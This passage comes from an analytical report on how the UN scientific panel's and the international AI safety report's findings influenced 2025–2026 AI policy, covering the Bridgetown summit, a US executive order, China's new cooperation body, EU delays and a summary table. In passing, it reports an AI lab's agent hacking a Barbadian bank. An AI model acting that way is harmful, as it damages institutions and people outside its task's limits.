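The summit ended with a call for UN members to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Guterres wanted them to develop it within a year. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists the framework's proposed elements, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries in implementing these measures. Gill described the framework as a structure that countries could use to build their own safety systems, not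 a treaty or regulation.

So far it is a proposal by the two hosts. The governments present did not negotiate the text, and it was unclear which would endorse it, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Guterres also wanted about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to help countries build AI capacity, but the closing statement named no donors. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to take up the proposal.

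The Panel seems to have contributed more to this meeting than to the September declaration. Some of its members were due to attend, and a thematic paper by the Panel supported testing AI in local languages. Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist on the Panel, explained that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Guterres opened the summit by calling for more capacity to test AI safety in local contexts, comparable assessments, and common terminology, according to WAM (2026).

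This is a plausible example of a finding informing a policy proposal. The finding is specific, it concerns people whom the leading developers often overlook, and the summit discussed what to do about it. But the proposal came from the head of the organisation that hosts the Panel, which is much weaker evidence than a finance ministry paying for such tests would be.

Small states also had demands that no scientific assessment could settle. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a laboratory whose agent hacked a Barbadian bank should pay for the damage. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and to make this a condition of buying it. Experts can tell her whether the cutoff would work, but a company will decide whether to accept the condition based on how much it wants the sale.

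### What the developers' home governments did

The United States and China did not sign the September declaration, and there is no public record of either signing a commitment at Bridgetown. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat to the summit, and Chinese experts were due to attend. Both governments took steps on AI in 2026, but few of these steps appear to draw on the assessments.

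The main American measure, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, provided for the voluntary previews of new models. It allows the government up to 30 days of access before release and expressly rules out a licensing system. The order predates both the Panel's first report and the disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face, so neither can have prompted it. The second Safety Report was already available, and one of its main findings is that pre-release tests are unreliable. But Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't directly mention testing, and a policy based on that report would probably have covered testing in more detail.

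American officials were also building their own coalition around other priorities. In late June the United States and 34 other countries issued a joint statement that favoured AI-driven growth. At Geneva, the White House adviser Katie Strickland talked mainly about adoption and economic growth. In September, Trump brought together several technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The agreement followed the incident and the executives' own warnings, which are enough to explain it without the Panel's brief.

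China has put more effort into new institutions. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its tentative headquarters. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it in July 2025, a month before the General Assembly created the UN Panel, so the Panel's findings cannot have prompted the idea. Chinese academics have welcomed the Panel's work. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises it for putting developing countries at the centre and providing a common starting point for discussion. The paper also calls for more independent testing and a unified channel for reporting incidents, which would require developers, including Chinese ones, to disclose more.

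The renewed dialogue between Washington and Beijing is the most important development for the two countries' AI policies. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university research centre, cites recent statements by the heads of AI companies in both countries as encouraging signs that the countries are converging on the importance of AI safety. There is no public sign that the scientific reports brought the two sides together, though the reports may still help negotiators agree on terms.

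Europe's response is harder to interpret. At Geneva the EU asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The same summer, it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Those duties mainly concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not the most advanced models, so the delay doesn't contradict the assessments' warnings about loss of control. But it shows that a government can support scientific assessment and still postpone rules that its companies find burdensome.

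### Decision by decision

| | Finding used | Binding? | Likely outcome without the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paris summit statement, February 2025** | None evident | No | The same statement |
| **Singapore Consensus, 2025** | The Safety Report's survey of risks and safeguards | No | A similar list of research priorities, with more groundwork to do |
| **EU Code of Practice, July 2025** | Same main dangers as the Safety Report; some of the same authors | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | A similar code, because the AI Act provided for one |
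| **California's SB 53, September 2025** | The Safety Report's risk categories, through the state's own report | Yes | A similar law |
| **US executive order, June 2026** | None evident | Voluntary for developers | The same order |
| **Geneva summary, July 2026** | Close match with the Panel on capacity as well as access | No | Much the same themes |
| **Finnish-Norwegian declaration, September 2026** | None named; some requests fit both assessments | No | Much the same text, prompted by the incident and company leaders |
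| **Bridgetown call, November 2026** | Possibly the Panel's work on testing in local languages | No | A similar call, perhaps with less about languages |

The last column is a judgement, and its later entries are the least certain because officials have published little about how they wrote these texts. Drafts and internal memos may eventually show more influence than the final texts do, especially where a minister read a summary without citing it.

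The assessments may also matter more to countries with fewer experts. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. He thought the world was in a good position analytically and that action now had to catch up. For a government without a response team, the next step is to hire and train people, and neither assessment provides money for this.
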